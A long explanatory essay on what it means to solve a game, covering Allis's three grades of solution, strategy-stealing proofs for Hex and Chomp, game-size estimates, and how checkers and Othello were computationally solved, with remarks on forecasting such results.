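# Solved games and beaten games: what each term means and how it changes a forecast

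## What it can mean to say that machines have broken a game

Solving a game means finding out how it ends when neither player makes a mistake. Mathematicians have worked on that problem for about a century. Computer scientists joined them later, and also set out to write programs that beat strong human players. *Solving games*, a survey by Heule and Rothkrantz from Delft University of Technology, treats the two as separate lines of research with substantially different methods. In ordinary conversation, people say that machines have "solved", "cracked" or "beaten" a game when either effort has succeeded, and sometimes when neither has.

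Solving a game and beating its best human players are separate achievements, as chess and Hex show. Computers have been beating human champions at chess since 1997, but nobody has proved whether perfect play from the opening position ends in a draw or a win. In Hex, two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. Mathematicians knew that the first player wins with perfect play on a square board of any size decades before programs could play well on large boards.

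People have long confused winning at a game with solving it. In 1959 Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which learned from experience, won a single game against a human master. Allis (1994), in *Searching for Solutions in Games and Artificial Intelligence*, the doctoral thesis that established most of the vocabulary used since, recalls that many people took this to mean that a machine had mastered checkers, and that some believed it had "solved" the game. Samuel's program had done neither. Programs began to compete with the best human players only in the early 1990s, and checkers was not solved until 2007, when researchers proved that it is a draw.

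### Why every finite game has a value

The standard definitions of solving apply to two-player, zero-sum games of perfect information. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain equals the other's loss, so the players have no reason to cooperate. Perfect information means both players can always see everything that determines the state of play and its possible continuations. Chess, checkers, Othello and Go all qualify, but bridge does not because the players hold hidden cards. Heule and Rothkrantz also exclude games with dice.

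*Fun with Combinatorial Games* (Wagner, 2018), a handout adapted from Thomas S. Ferguson's *Game Theory*, begins with a very small game in this class. The game starts with a pile of 21 chips (called stones from here on). Two players take turns removing one, two or three stones, and whoever takes the last one wins.

We can find the winner by working backwards from the end. With one, two or three stones left, the player to move takes them all and wins. With four left, every move leaves one, two or three, so the player to move loses. With five, six or seven left, the player to move can leave four and win. With eight left, every move leaves five, six or seven, so the player to move loses again. The pattern repeats, so the player to move loses at 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20, and wins from every other pile. The game starts with 21 stones, so the first player wins.

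This method is called backward induction, and it is not specific to games with stones. The rules fix the result of every finished position, and the result of any other position can be worked out once all its successors have results. If some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, the player to move can win. If every move leads to a position the opponent wins, the player to move loses. Otherwise, the best available result is a draw. If the procedure never assigned a result to some position, it would also never assign one to at least one of that position's successors, then to one of that successor's successors, and so on without end. A finite game has no endless lines of play, so the procedure must reach the opening position. The result it assigns there is the game value, which is the outcome when both sides play perfectly. Perfect play means play that secures at least that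 value whatever the opponent does.

Solving a game in which pieces can move back and forth indefinitely takes one more step. *Solution Methods for Two Player Games* (Müller, 2023) describes how programs find all the positions that are won or lost in one move, then in two, and so on until no new ones appear. The rules of the game then decide the remaining positions, often as draws.

Textbooks usually credit the theorem to the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo and his 1913 article on chess. Schwalbe and Walker (1997), in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*, reread the article and found the credit only partly deserved. Zermelo did define a winning position in mathematical terms, and his definitions underlie the modern versions of the theorem. But he cared more about how many moves a win could take, and he did not use backward induction. The first proof by that method seems to be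 von Neumann and Morgenstern's, in 1944. The Hungarian mathematician László Kalmár gave the clear statement, in a paper of 1928–29, that every position is either a win for one player, a win for the other, or a draw that both can hold.

The theorem guarantees that chess has a value. It gives no hint of which one.

### Three grades of solution

Allis found no agreement on what "solved" meant and set out three definitions. He took two of their names from Paul Colley and the third from Donald Michie.

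A game is ultra-weakly solved when someone has proved the value of the starting position. The proof need not include a strategy. For the 21-stone game, it would show only that the first player wins. A person who knew only that would ask to go first but wouldn't know which moves to make.

A game is weakly solved when someone has a strategy that secures the game value from the starting position against any opponent. In the 21-stone game, the first player can win by taking 1 stone and then taking 4 − *x* whenever the opponent takes *x*. Each exchange removes four stones, so the opponent faces piles of 20, 16, 12, 8 and 4, and the first player takes the last stone. The strategy doesn't help in positions that it never produces. If the opponent goes first and takes 2, for example, 19 stones remain. Taking 3 to leave 16 is a winning move, but a player who knows only this strategy would have no way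 to find that move.

A game is strongly solved when perfect play is known from every legal position. In this game, the winning strategy is to leave a multiple of 4, so from a pile of *n* stones a player takes the remainder when *n* is divided by 4. If the remainder is zero, every move loses against perfect play.

The grades are nested. A strong solution is also a weak one, and anyone with a weak solution can find the game's value by having the solving program play one game against itself. Allis uses "solved" on its own only for games that are at least weakly solved, because an ultra-weak solution may not provide a strategy for playing.

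Even a program that weakly solves a game need not exploit its opponent's mistakes. Tic-tac-toe is a draw with perfect play, so a program that weakly solves it need only draw every game, even when its opponent blunders. If one side can force a win, any strategy counts as "perfect" for the other side. With 21 stones, for example, the first player can force a win, so the second player can make any legal moves.

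Allis attached a condition to the weak and strong grades: the strategy must run "under reasonable resources". Without this condition the distinctions would disappear, because backward induction is a strategy for every finite game. A competent programmer could quickly write a correct version for chess, but it would never finish computing its first move. Allis suggested a limit of several minutes per move on a state-of-the-art computer, while admitting that this was open to discussion. The limit applies only to playing the strategy. Finding it may take years of computation, provided that a program can then use the results during play. The term "state-of-the-art" complicates forecasts, because a strategy too slow for the machines of 1994 may run comfortably on those of 2026, so a method could in principle become a solution without any change to its code.

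### What a champion's defeat would leave open

Suppose that the world champion at 21 stones knows only to take everything when three or fewer remain, and otherwise moves at random. A program follows the same rule, except that it also leaves four whenever it finds five, six or seven. No move can reduce the pile from eight or more to below five, so every game reaches five, six or seven. The program wins if it moves next, and if the champion moves next, the champion picks the right move one time in three. The program therefore wins at least two games in three on average, and in a long enough match it will win the title.

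Against a child who has learned the multiple-of-4 rule, the program always loses when the child starts. When the program starts, it wins only if it happens to pick the right number four times in a row. It has a one-in-three chance each time, so it wins one game in 81 on average. The program really did beat the champion, but that win did not establish the value of the game or a strategy for securing it, let alone a rule for every pile.

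Ahmad, Sturtevant and Bowling (2021), in *Measuring the Solution Strength of Learning Agents in Adversarial Perfect Information Games*, make the same complaint about how researchers evaluate real programs. Match results only rank the players, and the winner may have met worse strategies than its own. They propose to measure a program against Allis's grades instead: how often it reaches the game value when it plays itself, how often it does so against every possible line of replies, and how accurately it judges and plays every position. They applied the idea to a small version of Chinese checkers with three pieces a side, for which a solver had already worked through all 320,320 positions. The method only works when the right answers are already known, which they are not for full-size chess and Go.

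### How large the games are

Researchers measure the size of a game by its state space, which is the set of all legal positions, and by its game tree, which contains every possible sequence of moves. The size of the tree is roughly the number of ways a game can go. It is usually much larger than the number of positions because players can reach the same position by many routes. The 21-stone game has only 22 possible pile sizes, including zero, but 223,317 possible games. Tic-tac-toe has 5,478 legal positions, and Allis puts the size of its tree at 362,880.

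For serious games both figures are estimates. Allis estimates the size of the game tree by raising the average number of available moves to the power of the average length of a game. Chess, with about 35 available moves and 80 single moves in a game, comes to 35⁸⁰, or about 10¹²³. The table sets his figures beside those in a later survey, Hsu (2015), in *Two-Player Perfect Information Games*.

| Game | Choices per move | Single moves per game | Positions (Allis) | Positions (Hsu) | Game tree (both) |
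|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 2.8 | 70 | 10¹⁸ | 10²¹ | 10³¹ |
| Othello | 10 | 58 | 10²⁸ | 10²⁸ | 10⁵⁸ |
| Chess | 35 | 80 | 10⁵⁰ | 10⁴⁶ | 10¹²³ |
| Go | 250 | 150 | 10¹⁷² | 10¹⁷² | 10³⁶⁰ |

The two surveys' estimates of the number of possible positions differ by a factor of a thousand for checkers and ten thousand for chess, so such numbers should be treated as rough. In 1994 Allis put the limit of what computers could solve by listing every position at about 10¹¹ positions. Müller reports a 2014 supercomputer calculation that covered 3 × 10¹⁵ positions of the board game Pentago. Chess has at least 10³⁰ times as many positions as that, so the disagreement between the surveys hardly matters for chess.

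But checkers and Othello also lie beyond that limit, and researchers have weakly solved checkers, while *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) reports a weak solution of Othello. This is possible because a proof does not have to examine every possible game. To prove that the first player wins at 21 stones, it is enough to find one winning move at each of the first player's turns and check every move the opponent could make. That leaves 3⁵ = 243 of the 223,317 games. This reduced tree is called the proof tree, and Allis expects a search with ideal move ordering to examine about the square root of the full game tree's size. For chess, the square root is still more than 10⁶¹.

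Some games allow far greater savings. Heule and Rothkrantz compare qubic, a three-dimensional tic-tac-toe on a 4 × 4 × 4 board, with the African sowing game awari. Qubic has some 10³⁰ positions and was solved in 1980, with a solution that stores moves for 2,929 of them. Awari has only about 10¹² positions but was not solved until 2002, when its solvers worked through nearly all of them. Go-moku, five in a row on a 15 × 15 board, has an estimated 10¹⁰⁵ positions, vastly more than chess, but Allis solved it with a stored tree of fewer than 140,000. The player who moves first in qubic and go-moku can keep making threats that the opponent has to answer, which greatly reduces the number of positions a solution has to cover. Allis saw much less of that effect in chess. A forecaster who estimates a date from the table of sizes is therefore assuming that nobody will find a shortcut. That assumption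 looks reasonable for chess and Go, but it would have been badly wrong for qubic.

A claim that machines have broken a game may thus rest on any of five criteria, and the forecaster has a different question to answer under each:

- Someone has proved the game value, with or without a strategy. Is there an argument that settles the winner, possibly one that needs no computer?
- A perfect strategy is in hand, from the starting position or from every position. Can anyone finish the computation, and can a program then use the result at the board?
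- The game is essentially solved, the term Müller repeats for one form of two-player poker: play is so close to perfect that a lifetime of games could not reveal the difference. How small must the remaining error be, and can anyone measure it?
- A program has beaten the strongest humans. Which humans, over how many games and under what conditions?
- No opponent can exploit the program, even one who knows its strategy completely and prepares against it. Who has tried, and how hard?

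## Proving who wins without knowing how: strategy-stealing results

A short argument proves that the first player can always win Hex on a board with equal sides, but it doesn't show how, so in Allis's terms Hex is only ultra-weakly solved. There is still a good case for regarding the question of who wins as settled. The answer follows from the rules, so once someone has proved it, no stronger program can overturn it, whereas a program that beats every rival this year may lose to a new one next year. The proof also covers boards of every size at once, while computers have to work through them one by one. Readers can check it in a few minutes, without trusting anyone's software.

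### Nash's argument for Hex

Piet Hein, a Danish mathematician and poet, invented Hex in 1942, and the American mathematician John Nash rediscovered it at Princeton in 1948. The board is a rhombus of hexagonal cells, usually 11 on each side. Black and White take turns placing a stone on any empty cell, and the stones never move. Black goes first and tries to connect the top edge to the bottom, while White tries to connect left to right. Lagarias and Sleator's *Who Wins Misère Hex?* sets out the argument usually credited to Nash.

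The proof starts from the fact that Hex has no draws. On a full board, consider the group of black stones that connect to the top edge through other black stones. If this group reaches the bottom edge, Black has won. If it doesn't, white stones line its whole border, and on a hexagonal grid those stones touch one another and form a chain from left to right, so White has won. On a square grid like Go's, as Hsu points out, stones can block a chain without being connected themselves. The two players cannot both have a chain, because the chains would have to cross. Hex is also finite, so one of the players must have a winning strategy.

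Next, an extra stone of your own never hurts, because a winning chain still wins when its owner has another stone elsewhere. *A Brief Review of Fixed Points, Hex Game and Hex Theorem* (2025) explains that if your strategy later requires the cell where the extra stone already sits, you can place a stone anywhere else that turn. Otherwise, the extra stone makes no difference.

Now suppose that White, who moves second, had a winning strategy. Black could put a first stone anywhere, pretend it isn't there, and treat White's reply as the opening move of a new game in which Black goes second. Black then follows White's strategy, swapping the colours and reflecting the board so that top and bottom trade places with left and right. Whenever the strategy calls for the cell under the ignored stone, Black places a new stone on any empty cell and ignores that one instead. The ignored stone can't hurt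 Black, so Black wins. This contradicts the assumption that White's strategy always wins, so White has no winning strategy and Black must have one.

Black can still lose by opening on the wrong cell. The arbitrary first stone is only a step in the proof, because the strategy that Black "steals" turns out not to exist. On a 2 × 2 board, two cells touch all the others, while the two in the sharp corners do not touch each other. If Black opens on one of the well-connected cells, either cell in the opposite row completes the chain, and White can block only one of them. If Black opens in a sharp corner, only one cell in the opposite row touches the stone. White takes that cell and then has two ways to complete a White chain.

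Larger boards are much harder to analyze. *Solving 10x10 hex* (Pawlewicz and Hayward, 2013) reports the winner after various openings on a 9 × 9 board. Black wins after opening at a2 or a4 on the edge, but loses after opening at a3, the cell between them. Pawlewicz and Hayward's program took 80 days to establish the a3 result.

### What the argument needs

Hsu lists four conditions for strategy-stealing: the game must be symmetric, its history must not matter, it must always have exactly one winner, and an extra move must never be a disadvantage. Changing the rules of Hex slightly, or considering a similar game, shows what each condition does.

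Making one side of the board a cell longer than the other breaks the game's symmetry. Pawlewicz and Hayward show how to divide a 6 × 7 board into 21 pairs of cells. White, who owns the longer edges, has the shorter distance to cover and can win, even when moving second, by answering every move with the other cell of the pair. Black can't steal this strategy, because Black has a longer distance to cover and a reflected copy of the pairing doesn't fit the board. White can also use the pairing to find each move, whereas Nash's argument doesn't provide any moves.

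Tic-tac-toe is symmetric, and an extra mark never hurts, but because the game can end in a draw, strategy-stealing shows only that the second player can't force a win. Proving a first-player win this way also requires showing that draws are impossible. *Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive* (Bodwin and Grossman, 2019) gives an example in which two players take turns claiming the lines that join a set of points. The first to own every line among some fixed number of the points wins. Ramsey's theorem guarantees that with enough points someone must succeed, so the first player has a winning strategy.

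Misère Hex reverses the goal of Hex, so the player who connects their two edges loses, and an extra stone might be a burden. Lagarias and Sleator prove that the first player wins when the side of the board has an even number of cells, and the second player wins when it has an odd number. They suppose that the winner had a strategy that always left at least one cell empty at the end. The loser could then steal that strategy, because the spare cell would always leave room for a move, which leads to a contradiction. The loser can therefore prolong the game until the board is full, and whoever has to fill the last cell loses. On a 1 × 1 board, for instance, the first player has to fill the only cell and connects at once.

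That proof also doesn't provide a full strategy. Martin Gardner, who popularized Hex in his *Scientific American* column, wrote in 1988 that nobody knew a winning line for the first player even on a 4 × 4 board. *A Reverse Hex Solver* (2017) presents a program that can solve any position on boards up to 6 × 6, the hardest in less than four hours.

The condition about history matters because, in the stolen game, Black reaches each position by a different sequence of moves from the one the strategy was designed for. This is harmless in Hex, where only the stones on the board count. But some rules of Go forbid players to recreate an earlier position, so a move could be legal in the imagined game and illegal in the real one.

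### Chomp

Strategy-stealing can also work when an extra move may be harmful. In Chomp, two players share a rectangular chocolate bar whose top right square is poisoned. They take turns picking a square and eating it along with everything below it and to its left. Whoever eats the poisoned square loses.

Bodwin and Grossman give the argument for any bar with more than one square. Suppose the first player eats only the bottom left square. If the second player has no winning reply, this was a winning move. Otherwise, the winning reply removes a rectangular block that would have included the bottom left square anyway, so the first player could have eaten the whole block at the start and reached the same position. Either way, the first player has a winning move.

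The 3 × 3 bar is small enough to show which of the two cases applies. If the first player nibbles the corner, the second player can eat the centre square and everything below and to the left of it. That leaves the poisoned square with two arms of two squares each. The second player then copies every bite on the opposite arm until only the poison remains. So nibbling the corner loses, and the first player can win by opening with the 2 × 2 block instead. On every larger square bar, the first player also wins by leaving only the poisoned square and its two arms. For rectangular bars in general, however, Bodwin and Grossman leave open whether there is an efficient way to find the winning first move.

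### Chess, Go and the swap rule

In chess, a player who would be safe if they could pass sometimes loses because they have to move. This is called zugzwang. Nobody has proved that White is not in zugzwang at the start of the game, though chess players think it unlikely.

The blog post *Chess. Solved?* considers a variant in which either player may skip a turn. If Black had a winning strategy in this variant, White could skip the first turn and use that strategy with the colours reversed. If Black kept skipping in reply, White could do the same, and the game would be a draw by repetition. Black therefore has no forced win. Claude Shannon had made the same point in 1950. The argument does not determine whether the variant is a draw or a win for White.

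It also doesn't settle anything about ordinary chess. The post includes an endgame that White wins under the usual rules because Black eventually has to give way. If skipping is allowed, Black answers each skip with another skip and holds the draw. The author still thinks that someone "could easily use a trick and solve chess soon". The example gives little support for "easily", because the trick worked only after the author removed the rule that players must move, which is what makes chess difficult for arguments of this kind.

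Go already allows passing, so if White, who moves second, had a winning strategy in a game without compensation points, Black could pass on the first move and adopt it. If White passed as well, the game would end on an empty board with the scores level. Black can therefore secure at least a draw. But in modern Go, White receives compensation points for moving second, known as komi, which Hsu gives as 7.5 points in 2011. By passing, Black would move second but not gain the komi, so a strategy that wins for White might lose for Black, and the argument gives no result for the modern game.

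To offset the first player's advantage, competitive Hex lets the second player switch colours after seeing the opening move. Hex has no draws, so the position after that move is a win for one colour or the other, and the second player can choose the winning one. With this swap rule, Hex is therefore a win for the second player instead. The proof again doesn't show how to win, because the second player still has to work out which colour is winning. Anyone who forecasts or reports a result about Hex has to state whether the swap rule applies.

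### The missing move

A player can't use these proofs to choose moves. Someone who knows Nash's argument still can't work out from it where to put the first stone on an 11 × 11 board or how to answer the opponent's reply.

Bodwin and Grossman sharpen the complaint with an example. If any game without draws gains a rule that one player begins by choosing which side to play, that player has a winning strategy, because one of the sides must have one. With the same rule in chess, the player who chooses colours can secure at least a draw. The proof is valid for a game almost identical to chess, but we learn nothing about chess from it.

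One reply is that mathematicians who find a game's value have solved their problem, even if computer scientists haven't solved theirs, which is to find a strategy. This seems right for Hex. The proof depends on a real fact about the board, that one player must always connect, and it holds for infinitely many sizes that no computer will ever solve. It has also helped with the computing. *New Hex Patterns for Fill and Prune* (Fabiano and Hayward, 2020) mentions that earlier solving programs used strategy-stealing arguments to discard moves. The reply is much weaker for chess with a choice of colours, where the mathematical question was trivial, so how much an ultra-weak solution is worth depends on what the proof had to establish.

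There is also a theoretical reason to think that winning strategies of this kind are hard to find. In 1981 Stefan Reisch proved that deciding who wins from an arbitrary Hex position is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, however long it takes. The complete problems are the hardest in the class. A fast method for any of them would yield a fast method for every problem in the class, and few researchers expect that such a method exists.

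Reisch's theorem leaves open whether a player could win from the empty board without ever meeting one of the hard positions. Bodwin and Grossman therefore studied how hard it is to find a winning first move when strategy-stealing guarantees that one exists. They start with an arbitrary Hex position and build a larger symmetric game around two copies of it. The first player must have a winning move in the larger game, and knowing that move is enough to tell which colour wins the original position. A fast general method for finding winning first moves would thus solve Reisch's problem too.

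Their theorem applies to a broad class of games that includes Hex, and they prove a matching theorem for a class that includes Chomp. But a hard class can contain easy games, so the theorems don't rule out a simple rule for opening on an empty Hex board. *On 3-terminal positions in Hex* (Demer and Selinger, 2025) describes Bridg-It, a close relative of Hex in which players connect dots instead of filling cells. An efficient algorithm can find the winner of any Bridg-It position.

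### Hex, one board at a time

Without such a rule, researchers have had to find strategies for each board size separately. The table combines dates from Müller, Hsu, Fabiano and Hayward, and Pawlewicz and Hayward. The last column shows how many times Pawlewicz and Hayward's program called its solving routine to settle the centre opening.

| Board | First opening solved | All openings solved | Solver calls for the centre |
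|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 1994 or 1995 | by 2000 | 2 |
| 7 × 7 | 2001 | 2003 | 68 |
| 8 × 8 | 2002 | 2009 | 19,554 |
| 9 × 9 | 2003 | 2012 | 912,352 |
| 10 × 10 | 2013 | no; four winning openings known by 2020 | 5,821,097,789 |
| 11 × 11 | none | no | unknown |

Jing Yang worked out the first solutions for the 7 × 7, 8 × 8 and 9 × 9 boards by hand, dividing each board into local patterns that could be handled separately. Computer programs did not catch up until around 2010.

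They did so largely by learning what they could leave out of the search. Two stones that don't touch may share two empty neighbouring cells. If the opponent takes one, the player takes the other, so the program can count the stones as connected without searching further. Other cells are dead: no stone placed there could affect the result, so the program can fill them with either colour. According to Pawlewicz and Hayward, the computation for the 7 × 7 board took five days in 2003. The University of Alberta, whose researchers wrote many of these programs, says that by May 2010 their solver could solve every 7 × 7 opening in 10 minutes, about 700 times faster. If computers had doubled in speed every two years, hardware would account for a factor of only about 11.

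Nobody has yet found a winning strategy for the standard 11 × 11 board. *Quixo Is Solved* (2020), a paper about a different board game, lists the strategy as unknown, and in July 2025 Demer and Selinger wrote that concrete strategies were known only for some very small boards. They did find a winning strategy on 11 × 11 for a player who starts with two stones instead of one.

Solving the centre opening on 10 × 10 took almost 64 days on 24 processor threads. The number of solver calls had grown by a factor of about 47 from 8 × 8 to 9 × 9, and by about 6,400 from 9 × 9 to 10 × 10. If the next increase falls between those two factors, and running time grows in proportion, the same machine would need between 8 and 1,100 years to solve the centre opening on 11 × 11. That range is too wide to be much help in forecasting when a full strategy will be found, and one good idea about pruning could make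 it obsolete.

In *Why Hex*, Gao doubts that 11 × 11 Hex will be solved without an overwhelming increase in pruning, because the number of positions grows faster than the known shortcuts can remove them. Consistent with this, Fabiano and Hayward found more than 100 new patterns that let a program fill in cells, but the patterns only slightly reduced the work on 8 × 8 openings. Gao adds that neural networks would not necessarily help, because even if one always guessed the winning move, the program would still have to check the guess against every possible reply, and that alone might be too much work. Gao suggests teaching programs to break the board into separate parts, much as Yang did.

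### Why hardware trends can't date a proof

Hein invented Hex in 1942, and his notes for a lecture in 1943 already state that the first player can always win in theory. The first winning strategy for a 7 × 7 board came 58 years later, and the 11 × 11 board still has none. A forecaster in 1942 who tried to predict when we would know who wins, by projecting when machines would have enough computing power to solve Hex, would have given a date far too late. Even now, that method is of little use for predicting when someone will find the strategy.

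A proof of this kind requires an idea, and nobody can say in advance how much computation that idea will replace. It may come within a year of the game's invention or never. Hsu's conditions show where to expect a proof quickly. If a new game has players place pieces on a symmetric board, extra pieces never hurt and draws are impossible, its value is known immediately. Chess and Go with komi don't meet these conditions, so a proof for either would need a different argument.

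Let X be the claim that the player to move wins a Chomp bar once its bottom left corner is gone. If X is false, the first player wins the full bar by eating that corner. If X is true, the second player would have a winning reply to that move, so the first player wins by making the reply first. "X or not X" is always true, so the first player wins without anyone knowing which case holds. Bodwin and Grossman suggest that more complicated statements that are always true, involving several unknown positions, could settle other games in the same way. They say it is easy to invent artificial games that work like this, and they pose the search for a natural one as an open problem.

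If a forecasting question about chess counts a proof of the game's value without a strategy for achieving it, the question could resolve "yes" in any year, including next year. The probability may be very small, but the prospect of faster computers is no reason to assign it only to later decades.

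## Having a perfect strategy in hand: weak and strong solutions

A proof like Nash's does not show a player which moves to make, so many researchers call a game solved only when someone has a strategy that a person or program can follow.

A good argument for this stricter standard is that a strategy can be tested. Anyone who doubts that checkers is a draw can play the program and try to beat it. The guarantee also covers every opponent, including future ones, which no match record can do. In 1994 the checkers champion Marion Tinsley fell ill and withdrew partway through a title match against Chinook, a program from the University of Alberta, so the match never settled which was better. Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007), in *Checkers Is Solved*, argue that a solution answers the question, because a perfect program never loses and even Tinsley sometimes blundered. This is slightly overstated,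 because a weak solution need not punish the mistakes of weaker players, so a program that never loses could still finish behind a champion in a tournament.

Researchers find such strategies by working backwards from finished games, by searching forwards from the opening, or by doing both until the two calculations meet.

### Working backwards from finished games

An endgame database lists the exact value of every position with only a few pieces left. To build one for checkers, a program starts with the one-piece positions, which are wins for whoever owns the piece. It then works out every two-piece position, then every three-piece position, and so on. Captured pieces never return, so a position's value depends only on positions with the same number of pieces or fewer.

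Within a stage, pieces can move back and forth, so play can return to an earlier position. *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* (Gévay and Danner, 2014) describes the usual way to handle this. The program gives each unfinished position a counter equal to the number of moves available there. It then works backward from each position whose result is known to all the positions that lead to it. If the player to move in the known position loses, every position one step back is a win, because the player there can choose the move that leads to it. If the player to move in the known position wins, the move leading to it loses, and the program subtracts one from the previous position's counter. A position is a loss when its counter reaches zero, since every move from there gives the opponent a win. When the program has no more results to pass back, all the remaining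 positions are draws.

Suppose White has three moves and two of them let Black win. White's counter falls from 3 to 1. If the third move leads to a position where both sides can move back and forth forever, that position never gets a result, so White's counter stays at 1 and White's position is also a draw.

A table of wins, losses and draws is not always enough to play from. A program in a winning position could keep choosing moves that preserve the win but repeat earlier positions, and never finish the game. Gévay and Danner therefore also store the number of moves each win will take, and their program always picks a move that reduces it. That number can be large. Schaeffer and colleagues mention a ten-piece checkers position where the win takes a sequence of 279 single moves.

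Storage limits this method. Checkers starts with 24 pieces, and it has 6,972 positions with two pieces, 7.1 million with four, 406 billion with eight and about 35 trillion with ten.

### Searching forwards from the opening

A forward search begins at the opening position and builds a proof tree. The tree contains one good move on each turn of the player with the strategy and every possible reply on each of the opponent's turns. In a four-move game with three choices at every move, a proof that the first player wins covers 1 × 3 × 1 × 3 = 9 of the 81 possible games.

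Proving a draw takes about twice as much work, because it requires two strategies. One set of 9 games shows that the first player can avoid losing, and another set of 9 shows the same for the second player. The sets share one game, in which both players follow their strategies, so the proof covers 17 of the 81 games. The saving grows quickly as the game gets longer. If it lasted 20 moves, there would be about 3.5 billion ways to play it, and a proof of a draw would need only 118,097 of them.

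In the checkers proof, for example, White has seven replies to one of Black's opening moves. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that one reply leads to a draw, so White can secure at least that. To show that none of the other six wins for White, they found one answer to each that lets Black draw, and left Black's other answers unexamined. Some of those six replies may lose for White, but that would not affect the proof.

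A program gets these savings only if it tries the right moves first. If it starts with a bad move, it may search for a long time before ruling it out. One remedy is proof-number search, which keeps a running estimate of how many more positions it must settle to complete each part of the proof. When the player with the strategy is to move, one good move is enough, so the program takes the lowest estimate among the available moves. When the opponent is to move, the strategy must deal with every reply, so the program adds the estimates together. It always works next on the unfinished part with the lowest estimate. Other things being equal, it looks at a move that leaves the opponent two replies before a move that leaves thirty.

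Neural networks can improve these estimates. *Relevance-Zone Reduction in Game Solving* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) studies Killall-Go, a version of Go in which White wins by keeping a single group of stones alive. It builds on a solver whose network predicts how large a proof will be instead of who is likely to win. That solver solved 16 selected openings on a 7 × 7 board, but the full 7 × 7 game remained unsolved, even though many Go experts believe that White wins.

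### Checkers

Schaeffer's team began computing checkers endgames in 1989 and had databases for up to eight pieces by 1996. (Schaeffer, Björnsson and colleagues' earlier paper, *Building the Checkers 10-Piece Endgame Databases*, gives 1993 instead of 1996.) The rest of the game was still too large, and the team stopped work. When they resumed in 2001, they recomputed in a month what had taken seven years. By 2005 they had the value of every position with ten pieces or fewer, a total of 39 trillion positions compressed into 237 gigabytes.

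That is still only about one in 13 million of all checkers positions. The forward search had to connect the opening to the database, and the rules made this easier. Captures are mandatory, so pieces disappear quickly and most lines are soon down to ten pieces.

One program managed the proof tree and chose which positions to examine. It sent them to about 50 computers, each running two solving programs. The first, Chinook, searched for about 15 seconds and usually returned only an estimate. If Chinook found no proof, the second program spent up to 100 seconds on a form of proof-number search.

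Chinook's estimates also helped to organize the work. The manager first treated any sufficiently good score as a win and any sufficiently bad one as a loss, and completed a proof on that assumption. It then repeatedly raised the threshold and filled in whatever the stricter standard left open, until the threshold reached the score of a guaranteed win and no assumptions remained. The early rounds outlined the proof with little computation, so the heavy computation went mostly into positions that mattered to the proof.

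According to Scientific American's *Computers Solve Checkers*, the program traced the last branches on 27 April 2007, 18 years after the project began. Checkers is a draw if both sides play perfectly, as strong players had long suspected.

The proof tree held about ten million positions, and settling each one meant searching roughly ten million more, for a total of about 10¹⁴. Schaeffer and colleagues compare this with using only a database or only a forward search. A database for the whole game would need 5 × 10²⁰ entries, or perhaps 10¹⁸ bytes after excellent compression. A forward search without databases would have to visit about 10²¹ positions, even on what they call unreasonably optimistic assumptions. Combining the two methods made the search about ten million times smaller than a forward search alone.

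The manager sent 15.1 million positions to the solvers, but the smallest proof found afterwards used 3.3 million. Nearly four-fifths of the work was therefore unnecessary, though nobody could have known in advance which positions to skip.

Checkers is weakly solved, so the program can draw from the starting position against anyone, playing either colour. But if the opponent makes a losing mistake, the proof tree may not contain the winning reply. A complete table of positions and their values would supply it, but is still far too large to build. The team stored only the top of the proof tree. When a game goes beyond the stored part, the program repeats the missing search, which takes about two minutes. This is within the limit of several minutes per move that Allis suggested for a usable strategy.

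A calculation this long could easily contain errors. The team checked its results for consistency, and other researchers independently verified some of the components. Schaeffer and colleagues add that a wrong value 40 moves into the game would almost certainly not change the result, because it would have to affect the outcome of every choice on the way back to the opening. This argument is convincing for a stray hardware fault but less so for a program bug, which could produce the same wrong value in many related positions. The independent checks are therefore better evidence.

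### Othello

Othello needs a different approach because no captures reduce the number of pieces. Each move adds a disc and turns over some of the opponent's, so the board is almost full near the end of the game. But the board starts with 60 empty squares and each move fills one, so no position can recur and the search is finite.

Takizawa split the game at two depths. The first was after ten moves, with 50 squares still empty. At that point there are 2,958,551 different positions in which the player to move can place a disc, counting mirror images and rotations as one position. Edax, a strong Othello program, evaluated each one for 10 seconds, and for longer if it looked close. Takizawa used these estimates to select 2,587 positions and predict a result for each, such that if every prediction was correct, the game had to be a draw.

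To prove the predictions, Takizawa searched from each of the 2,587 positions down to 36 empty squares, where a modified version of Edax could work out the result by searching to the end of the game. Whenever a result differed from its estimate, the procedure looked for further positions that needed solving. It finished after 1,505,367,525 positions with 36 empty squares. Edax had searched about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ positions, some 15,000 times as many as in the forward search for checkers. All 2,587 predictions were correct, so Othello is a draw.

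From the speed Takizawa reports for Edax, we can estimate that a single 3 GHz processor core would have needed about 1,300 years for the computation. Takizawa used a supercomputer at Preferred Networks, a Japanese company.

Much of this effort went into positions that looked completely one-sided. Takizawa found no margin large enough to justify skipping them and still calling the result a solution. A proof has to refute bad moves as well as good ones. Edax's estimates were also less reliable in strange positions that rarely come up between competent players, and some of these took a long time to settle.

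The resulting player looks up its moves in a table until 36 squares are empty and then switches to Edax. It always draws or wins. At the speed just mentioned, Edax would solve an average position at that point in about half a minute on one core, but some positions take far longer. Takizawa admits that the result barely qualifies as a weak solution. The claim depends on what counts as reasonable resources, and it will become easier to defend each year as home computers get faster.

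The 2023 paper is a preprint and reports no independent check of the computation. Takizawa ran most of it on machines with error-correcting memory and published the code and raw results, so other people can recheck any of the 1.5 billion positions with a different program. Rechecking even a random sample would expose a common error. On the published evidence, the case for Othello is still somewhat weaker than the one for checkers, where outside researchers verified part of the work.

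### Perfect play from every position

A strong solution has to cover positions that good players would never reach, as the 2002 solution of awari and the 2014 solution of Pentago do. In Pentago, players place a marble and then twist a quarter of the board. With perfect play, awari is a draw and Pentago is a win for the first player.

A weak solution can be feasible on boards too large for a strong one. In a bachelor's thesis on the Hawaiian game konane, Siefke (2026) weakly solved every board up to 7 × 7 but could build complete databases only up to 6 × 6. Attempts to weakly solve the 8 × 7 and 8 × 8 boards ran for 21 days before Siefke stopped them.

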